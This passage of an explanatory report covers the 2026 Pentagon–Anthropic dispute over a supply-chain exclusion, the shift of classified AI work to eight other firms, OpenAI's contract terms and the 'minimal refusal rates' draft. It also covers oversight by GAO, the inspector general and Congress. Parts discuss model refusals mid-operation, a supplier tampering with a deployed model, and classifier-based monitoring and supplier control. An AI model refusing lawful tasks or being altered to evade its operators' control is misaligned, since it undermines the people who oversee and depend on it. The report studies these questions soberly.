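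The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear a refusal in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the court relied on the refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had called a potential operation a breach of its terms. Lin gives a milder account of this January episode, in which an executive asked a question and Amodei then said there was no objection. Steptoe adds that the court resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

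Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA, like section 3252, requires malicious intent and that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic similarly argued that "otherwise manipulate" should refer to the same kind of conduct as the rest of its list, which begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contends that Congress's words show it had other threats in mind.

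The list partly supports the majority, since "extract data" does not mention malice. But every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, all of them fit the definition, and the others avoid exclusion only because the secretary judges it unnecessary. Courts defer heavily to that judgement.

The two courts disagree more sharply about the Constitution than about the statutes. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. There is good evidence for both views. Hegseth threatened on 24 February to make the designation if Anthropic refused the term, which supports the D.C. Circuit. Michael, however, wrote in his memorandum that the risk rose as Anthropic grew "increasingly hostile" in the press.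 Government lawyers also told Lin that they feared tampering with Claude regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the danger.

The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterwards. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the court excused the lack of earlier notice because the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

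### The army's case and the supplier's

Commanders need to know before an operation whether they can get help during it. If Anthropic's leaders really said that the military would have to telephone for an exception, any commander would have reason to object. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief on the government's side, states the principle well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a mission-critical supplier should not reserve control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's board. Even if Anthropic's limits are wise, another company's might be foolish or self-interested.

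The argument is a strong reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to bar Anthropic from other companies' defence work. An any-lawful-use clause does not solve the underlying problem either. Models refuse requests because of their training, not because of contract limits, so a supplier that signs the clause may still deliver a model that refuses or makes mistakes. The Pentagon finds that out by testing, and it has already tested Claude.

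Asked about the other companies on CNBC on 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic bars weapons development and battlefield management, and that the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from those firms' products. But his description of Anthropic's terms does not match the court records, which show only two remaining exceptions. RedState, which is sympathetic to the ruling, reports that Anthropic permitted weapons development. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never raised the subcontractor problem, and that ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontracts.

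Seventeen former national security officials argued against the exclusion in a brief on 20 October, supporting Anthropic's request for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They said that a department that can blacklist a supplier over contract terms can punish any safeguard it dislikes. MeriTalk quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also called it a sign of pretext that Hegseth announced his conclusion four days before the formal determination. The signers include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. The best-known signers served Democratic presidents, but the group also includes officials from Republican administrations.

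Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the government could now blacklist a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff to a war zone, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. FASCSA's definition probably does not cover the logistics company, because it concerns information technology. It fits the cloud provider better, since switching off a service changes how it operates.

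Anthropic's two limits also substitute for a law Congress could pass. A statute banning both uses would bind the government and every supplier, and it would take the decision away from company executives. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the law is the only limit on use. When the work is classified, the officials who want to use a model will often be among the few people who know whether they are complying with the law.

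### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to accept because challenges under FASCSA go to the D.C. Circuit, so the panel's reading will also govern the next excluded supplier.

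The full court had not acted on the rehearing request by early December. Such requests usually fail, but this case has a dissent and a conflicting ruling from California. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, and Morse picked them because the full court had intervened.

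The FASCSA exclusion still stands, but its reach is unclear. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. Steptoe notes that the Pentagon has never posted a formal exclusion order on SAM.gov, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. Contractors therefore have to infer from letters and certification requests what they may still use.

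Anthropic told the California court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and at least half of its defence-related revenue. Lin's March injunction stopped most of those actions, so the estimate remains untested. In November the company listed on the Nasdaq at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier might go out of business before it could win in court.

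### Removing Claude

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon had signed prototype agreements with three of Anthropic's rivals, but those agreements did not give the Pentagon three ready replacements. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael says that, whatever one thinks of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

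The 180 days ended on 1 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on the imagery programme Maven had moved months earlier. The military had meanwhile used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. Keeping a product in wartime service for months is hard to reconcile with calling it an urgent danger, though removing it overnight might have been more dangerous.

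Michael says Maven's users prefer the newer ChatGPT models and find xAI's Grok faster than either rival. But he is defending his own decision, and the Pentagon has published no comparison. One anonymous official told Vincent that using Claude at home, he or she did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mostly attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacks, such as the ability to build agents, so the complaint is weak evidence about the models themselves.

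The break was also less complete than the order to remove Anthropic from all Pentagon systems required. In November Michael said only that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for tasks Anthropic refuses. In April news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

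The Pentagon's contracts with other AI companies helped only after those companies' models were approved to run on classified networks and contractors had rebuilt their systems around the new models. That took more than six months, even though the suppliers were eager for the work. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the military replaced it.

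## The 2026 agreements to run AI models on classified networks

In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it ran through software from Palantir, a military data company. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon needed replacements quickly, and it reached deals for classified work with xAI and OpenAI that month and with Google in late April.

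On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, is about 300 words long. It gives no prices or dates, and the only contract term it includes is that the military may put the technology to "lawful operational use".

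### Secret and top-secret networks

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "impact levels" by how sensitive the data on them may be. GenAI.mil, the department's everyday AI platform, operates at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 is for secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 7 is a semi-official name for the systems that hold top-secret and other closely guarded material.

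These levels concern the security of the computers a model runs on. A model on a Level 7 network can still give bad answers, so approval for the network is not evidence that anyone has tested the model on tasks such as choosing targets.

The eight companies also do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the clouds that host them. Nvidia makes the chips and publishes its own models, and Reflection, a start-up, plans to publish models too. The Miami Herald's *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a reprint of a New York Times report, treats the cloud companies' deals as less significant because the agreements with model makers determine how the military can use AI in war.

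### Legal form and price

It is unclear whether all eight companies had signed contracts by 1 May. The department said in its press release that it "has entered into agreements", but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were on contract and others were still finalising the details. According to TechSpot, Reflection's spokeswoman described a "shared understanding" and a first step, which sounds more like a statement of intent than a purchase. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and AP could not establish in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* whether the announcement changed much for them.

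OpenAI's legal position is clearer. Its deal for classified networks amends the prototype agreement it signed in June 2025, so it remains outside most procurement rules and needed no new competition. That agreement now covers a service for classified networks across the military, much as the Army's prototype agreement with Pfizer covered 100 million doses of vaccine.

The Pentagon has not said how much it is paying the companies, or whether it is paying some of them at all. A month after the amendment, HigherGov's record of OpenAI's agreement still showed only about $2m, so either the classified work added almost no money or the money went through another contract. OpenAI does have other contracts. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that it has one worth $3.5m with the military's cyberwarfare branch, and that people need a SAM.gov account to view it.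 The military may also pay for models through the cloud companies that host them, in which case the model maker's contract would show little of the cost.

The Pentagon has not published its criteria for choosing the eight either. Newer suppliers said that getting onto secret and top-secret networks now took under three months, down from 18 months or more, according to KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, which carries a Reuters report. Their accounts do not show whether officials shortened the process by removing delays or by reducing checks.

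### OpenAI's amended contract

Of these agreements for classified networks, the government has partly released only OpenAI's. The Intercept obtained a version dated 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the deal "definitely rushed".

Under the amendment, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help personnel install and use the system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. Working that closely with users should help them notice early when the model fails, but it also makes the supplier harder to replace.

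The government blacked out the entire section of the amendment headed "System Oversight". The section might describe OpenAI's checks on how the military uses the model, the military's own checks, or both. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for xAI and Google. That is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because the government had not yet produced xAI's and Google's contracts for classified networks.

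OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after signing, says the military may not use the company's technology for mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract wording that OpenAI printed restricts the military less than these limits do. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If policy allows a weapon to act without a human, the printed clause does not forbid it. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much to the Pentagon's discretion.

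OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. Katrina Mulligan, who heads its national security partnerships, said the company accepted the "all lawful uses" language but made the department name the laws that constrained it, according to Fortune (2026). The printed text only partly supports this. It gives a date for one policy, the 2023 directive on testing autonomous weapons, but it also refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates. A government lawyer could argue that those terms mean the law and policy in force at the time of use.

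OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a connected weapon could take instructions from a model in a data centre. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) notes that cloud networks can run automated decision-making, although they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. It also reports that OpenAI had joined a team in a $100m Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, in which its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its policies.

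### The surveillance clause

The first version of the contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which critics thought would still allow extensive monitoring under some constraints. After a backlash from the public and its own staff, OpenAI renegotiated within days. The wording it published on 2 March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from commercial brokers. Covering purchased data is an improvement because it addresses part of Amodei's complaint about gaps in surveillance law. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

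The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may still leave the military free to analyse information about Americans that it picks up while watching someone else. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new text a significant improvement regarding surveillance but noted that it does not address autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Other lawyers doubted that OpenAI could enforce it.

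On 3 March the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The contract The Intercept obtained predates that wording. OpenAI told AP on 1 May that its agreement was the one it had announced in early March, which suggests that the new wording was kept, but only the company's version of it is public.

OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. That may be true of the technical safeguards, but Anthropic's old terms were stricter as written because they prohibited two uses even if they were legal.

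### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The documents the Pentagon released include a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes the passage. On 6 February, both sides signed a separate document in which OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003.

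OpenAI and the Pentagon say the released text was a draft. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the phrase, the company rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling has made this hard to check. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing in the released papers is marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer on the case first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that within hours, and said days later that it was not final. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. The 27 February contract has the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out.

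A mistaken release is plausible, since agencies do send out the wrong documents, and OpenAI would take a considerable risk by flatly denying something a court case might expose. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it has its own interest in the dispute. Releasing the signed P00003 would settle the question.

The text is only a draft, but it shows what the Pentagon wanted. That aim is not sinister in itself. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help The Intercept rank targets for drone strikes, and an army would stop using a planning tool that did the same. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the three-word phrase to mean little or no safeguards, but the phrase alone is not enough to establish that. The released pages omit the important detail of which refusals would remain.

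### What a supplier can see

A company that sells a model over the internet can usually keep records of requests, look for misuse, block a customer and correct a fault for everyone at once. On a classified network, only people with clearance can read the requests and answers. Anthropic loses access to Claude once the military installs it, and it told the D.C. Circuit in April that it has no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and he said he did not know.

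Anthropic therefore had to trust the customer to follow its usage limits, but OpenAI says it can verify compliance with its own. It runs a "safety stack" on the classified cloud, including classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI can update the classifiers, and its cleared staff stay "in the loop". Users of the unclassified GenAI.mil sent tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, well over 100,000 a day. If classified use came anywhere near that, staff could not check it by hand, and the classifiers would have to do nearly all the checking.

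A cleared employee who learned of a possible breach could raise it with the Pentagon but could not lawfully describe the details to a manager without clearance. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation, but its leaders might have to decide whether to do so without knowing exactly what had happened.

OpenAI's description also raises a problem for the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was a risk because it could tamper with Claude during an operation. If OpenAI does run and update its own safeguards in the Pentagon's cloud, it has more control over a model in use than Anthropic had.

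Under its Pentagon deal, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, and it agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive about classified military work.

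| Supplier | Limits on lawful uses | Who controls the safeguards | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | Two uses barred outright | Anthropic trains the model; the Pentagon tests each version | Nothing after installation |
| OpenAI, by its own account | Limits tied to named laws and policies | OpenAI | What its classifiers and cleared staff pick up |
| Google, as reported | No veto | Google, but it must adjust them on request | Not public |
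| The other six | Some reportedly have safeguards like those Anthropic wanted | Not public | Not public |

Secrecy also affects incident reports. If a model invents a fact in an intelligence summary, the developer learns of the error only if a user or a cleared engineer reports it, and may never receive the request that caused it. The developer then has trouble reproducing the fault, and its other customers don't benefit from the correction. The customer may therefore know about a problem that the supplier doesn't, whereas on the A-12 the contractors knew about the trouble before the officials in charge did. The 2025 agreements ask the companies to forecast the risks of their own models, which they will be doing without records from some of the most dangerous uses.

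Updates are slower too. Testing each new version protects the military against changes a supplier makes without warning, but it also delays repairs, so a known flaw can stay in service on a classified network after the developer has fixed it elsewhere. Other companies often work between the developer and the user, adapting commercial models to secret systems. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of one such firm, told Fortune (2026) that this was probably a $2bn market. Each of these companies might notice a fault, or might assume that someone else will report it.

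### Several suppliers instead of one

Emil Michael justifies the eight agreements by saying it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", which he says the Pentagon learned from Anthropic. He wanted companies with proprietary models, companies with open models, and cloud providers, so that the military would have alternatives. Open models reduce this dependence because the military can keep its own copy, which the supplier cannot withdraw. Michael has also described them as an American alternative to China's open models.

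Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the move "long overdue" in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. She thinks that staff who can compare several models on the same task will learn faster that the models differ and make mistakes. She added that staff need training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

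The Pentagon has good reason to want several suppliers, as the trouble over replacing Claude showed. But the count of eight overstates its alternatives, because only three of the companies were established makers of frontier models, and a cloud provider cannot replace a model that has been withdrawn. All eight accepted the lawful-use standard, so the Pentagon can make them compete on price and quality, but none offers the stricter terms that Anthropic wanted. Defence officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to give way, according to the New York Times report.

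That report also raises doubts about whether the Pentagon applied a single standard. People briefed on the talks said at least some of the companies had obtained safeguards similar to those Anthropic sought on drones and surveillance. A person familiar with one agreement told AP that it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. If these anonymous accounts are right, the Pentagon gave some suppliers much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Whether it did depends on the exact wording, since Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had also offered Anthropic some of its own language, and that Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside.

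### Senator Warren's questions

On 6 July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had earlier questioned xAI's award, wrote to Hegseth about the eight agreements. Warren (2026) asked for the full text of each one by 20 July, with answers in unclassified form as far as possible. She asked whether the terms were identical and, if not, why, and whether any company had received wording that the Pentagon refused Anthropic in February. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since 28 February, and OpenAI's website shows that they had.

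Several questions concerned Reflection, which had not publicly released a model when the Pentagon picked it. Officials could have tested an unreleased model in private, but outsiders had none to evaluate. Reflection's backers include 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm in which Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner. Warren asked for the criteria behind the choice and whether any official had discussed it with Trump Jr. or his representatives. She offered no evidence that anyone had. The Pentagon's interest in American open models would explain the choice without favouritism, but it does not explain why a company with no released model was ready for top-secret networks.

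Warren's other questions covered target selection, surveillance and testing. She noted that the Pentagon's only published evidence of success with AI was the number of people using it, and asked how the department compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models for a given task. She also pointed out that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons, so a lawful-use standard does not exclude them. Her letter loosely describes the commercial data that the Pentagon buys as "incidental collection", a term that normally means information about Americans that an agency gathers while targeting someone else. Bought data and incidental collection raise different legal problems, and OpenAI's March wording explicitly covers only bought data.

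It is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

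## Who can inspect the Pentagon's AI contracts

A senator in the minority party can write to the Defense Secretary about AI contracts, as Warren did in July 2026, but cannot make him answer. Other overseers can legally demand records, but they need to know what to ask for. This is difficult because the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to publish a list of its AI projects, as GAO noted in April.

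| Overseer | What it can demand | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Most Pentagon records, and suppliers' records under many larger agreements | Make the Pentagon follow its recommendations |
| Inspector general | Department records, and company documents by subpoena | Cancel a contract, or finish an audit that the Defense Secretary stops on national security grounds |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Test plans and results for the programmes the office oversees | Cover more than a fraction of the department's AI projects |
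| Congressional committees | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if the majority wants one | Enforce a subpoena quickly when the administration resists |
| Journalists and campaign groups | Unclassified records, if necessary by suing | Get military secrets or suppliers' confidential business information |

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a 2021 memorandum set out the effort's six principles and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks. In April 2026, 29 of the tasks were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

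The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI cover oversight, testing and monitoring, among other things, but they are weaker than rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, though people who build AI at the Pentagon understand that they matter (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

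GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI. The answers, as KJZZ and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) report them, were mixed:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four had not.
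- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Seven said someone would.

The first answer is probably less alarming than it looks. Almost any military AI system carries operational risks, so a team that has found some has at least been looking, and the four teams that had found none may be more worrying. The third answer is harder to excuse because AI systems can become less reliable over time, though some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

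The survey provides little evidence about frontier models because it ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. It opened four days before the Pentagon signed its first frontier agreement and closed months before ChatGPT reached classified networks. GAO updated its case summaries of ten projects to March 2026 but cautions that they are not representative of the department. Officials had counted 378 projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher.

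Two of the written replies bear more directly on the classified agreements. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, reports that a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent complained of having too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. If both problems persist, officials will have the fewest tools for checking models on classified systems, where outsiders also have the least access.

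The Responsible AI Division, which should help them, is part of CDAO, the office that signed the 2025 prototype agreements. In February 2026 the division had filled only three of the ten posts the Pentagon authorised in 2023, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while CDAO was restructuring. The division coordinates with the rest of the department through a council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said they had run into problems during the gap that working together could have eased.

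CDAO also has a conflict of interest. It both promotes AI and oversees its responsible use, and in August 2025 the Pentagon moved it from the deputy secretary's supervision to that of the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, who then led the talks with Anthropic. CDAO staff with concerns about a frontier agreement would now have to raise them with the official most invested in those agreements.

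The Pentagon has also changed the standard. GAO measured the projects against the 2021 principles, but Hegseth's January 2026 strategy says that Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses, and it directs CDAO to bring existing guidance into line. A future review could therefore find better compliance because the standard is different.

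GAO asked the Pentagon to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, which means little because that was only eight days after publication. It is more worrying that two older GAO recommendations were still open in May 2026. GAO had told the department to spell out who is responsible for collaboration on AI, and to assign someone to identify its AI workforce by a deadline. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO has now suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to act on those older recommendations.

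### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He said that many of its functions were redundant and that the change would save more than $300m a year.

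The armed services run most weapons tests themselves, and the director's staff review their plans and results. A staff of 46 may be enough to keep up with the largest programmes, but they could not also look closely at several hundred AI projects. An AI service that the Pentagon buys through a prototype agreement does not automatically fall under the office's oversight.

GAO also found that the department's testing policies did not fully match good practice, and it made 13 recommendations in December 2025, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO considers it good practice to involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital replicas of a system and collect users' opinions throughout the work. Repeated testing matters most for AI models because suppliers update them often.

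### The inspector general's audit of awards

In a memorandum of 20 November 2026, the inspector general announced an audit of how the Pentagon chooses companies. The audit aims to establish whether the awards complied with the law, and in particular whether officials had controls "for preventing improper influence and safeguarding nonpublic information", according to RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026). Auditors will give priority to high-value awards in industries that include rare earths, drones, rocketry and "super intelligence".

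That last phrase probably means AI. The Pentagon now has a Super Intelligence Office, which supports Maven and other digital programmes, according to Soldier Systems (2026). LB.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону проведе масштабний аудит оборонних контрактів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists artificial intelligence among the sectors and reports that the audit will cover purchasing by the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and two offices that finance companies.

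Four Democratic members of Congress, including Warren, had asked for an inquiry in August. They were responding to Washington Post reports that 15 companies backed by Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump had received about $3.2bn in federal contracts, loans and investments, most of it since their father returned to office. The brothers deny any impropriety, and a Pentagon official said political connections do not affect funding decisions. The audit is not limited to those companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks*.

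Two of the frontier AI awards, to xAI and Reflection, raise the questions the audit is meant to answer, because of Musk's government job and Reflection's link to Donald Trump Jr. It is uncertain whether the auditors will look at either award. A preference for high-value awards would make them more likely to choose xAI's agreement if they go by its ceiling, but not if they go by the money committed. LB.ua doesn't name CDAO among the offices, though the memorandum mentions one unnamed defence agency.

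Even if the auditors pick these awards, they will examine how officials made the choice, not whether the price was fair or the model was good. The inspector general says the audit is "appropriately scoped due to the OIG's limited resources", which suggests that auditors will review only a sample of awards. Results will also take time. The audit of the Army's urgency contracts that Seck reported in November had begun in 2025.

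The DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* covered CDAO's governance and buying of AI and made two recommendations. By the time of publication, CDAO had carried out one and agreed to the other. The evaluation predates all the frontier AI agreements.

President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's previous inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with the inspectors general of many other agencies, so there was reason to doubt that Storch's successor, Platte Moring, would investigate politically sensitive matters. Moring has opened an audit that may reach companies backed by the president's sons, which is some evidence that he will, though what he reports will be better evidence.

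The Pentagon's ordinary accounts give auditors a poor starting point. Sampson (2026), in *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities*, reports that the inspector general ranked fraud and the lack of a clean financial audit among the department's most pressing problems, days after the department failed its ninth audit in a row. This year, 14 of its 25 separately audited parts passed, up from 11. But AI spending can be spread across prototype agreements, cloud contracts and software suppliers, and a department with unreliable accounts will struggle to add it up.

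### Executive Order 14438

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, and their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers have their own copies of the agreements and of their correspondence with the Pentagon, so the chairs will not depend entirely on Hegseth for these records.

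On 20 November Trump signed an order that could stop Congress from getting information directly from contractors. Under Executive Order 14438, a contractor must immediately tell the White House and its contracting agency about any congressional request concerning its work for or communications with the executive branch. It must also withhold any communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. The rules also cover subcontractors and apply to requests that companies had already received, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from winning new ones.

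FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* quotes the administration's argument that officials need to discuss sensitive matters with contractors and will share less if they expect those discussions to reach Congress. The White House also says that members of Congress have been harassing private companies and that uncoordinated replies lead to duplicate work and separate lawsuits.

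A duty to give notice is fair because it would prevent a company from handing over privileged papers before the government had a chance to object. But the government could require notice without threatening companies with the loss of contracts. The order also gives the White House no deadline for reviewing a request, so a company could wait indefinitely for instructions while an investigation stalls.

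Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful", according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). The constitutional objection is that Congress has its own power to investigate, and a president cannot use contracts to stop companies from answering Congress. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop the order was "clearly unconstitutional". She also pointed out that whistleblower laws protect people who report misconduct to Congress but not a company that loses a contract for complying with a committee's request.

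Lawyers for contractors have narrower doubts. Attorneys at two firms questioned whether a company can safely rely on a claim of privilege made by an agency instead of the president, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*. A third firm asked whether the order covers requests from GAO. If it does, the White House could also delay GAO's access to suppliers' records. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) notes that the order does not bind companies until agencies inform them and require them to comply. The White House budget office has no deadline for its guidance on how agencies should do this.

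The order relies partly on a law about efficient government purchasing. President Biden used the same law in 2021 to require Covid-19 vaccination for contractors' staff, but courts blocked the requirement in much of the country. A judge may well ask how withholding papers from Congress relates to efficient purchasing.

If the order stands, its effect will depend on what a committee requests. A signed agreement is hard to describe as confidential advice to the president. That description more plausibly fits emails about why the Pentagon accepted a safeguard from one company but refused the same safeguard from another. Congress would need those emails to find out whether officials had treated Anthropic differently.

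Congressional subpoenas are slow to enforce. A company that defies one risks prosecution for contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Committees can sue instead. The House sued in 2012 for documents about a botched operation to track smuggled guns, and the case was settled in 2019. Congress can act faster by withholding money from the Pentagon until it hands over what a committee wants, but that requires a spending law, which the president can veto.

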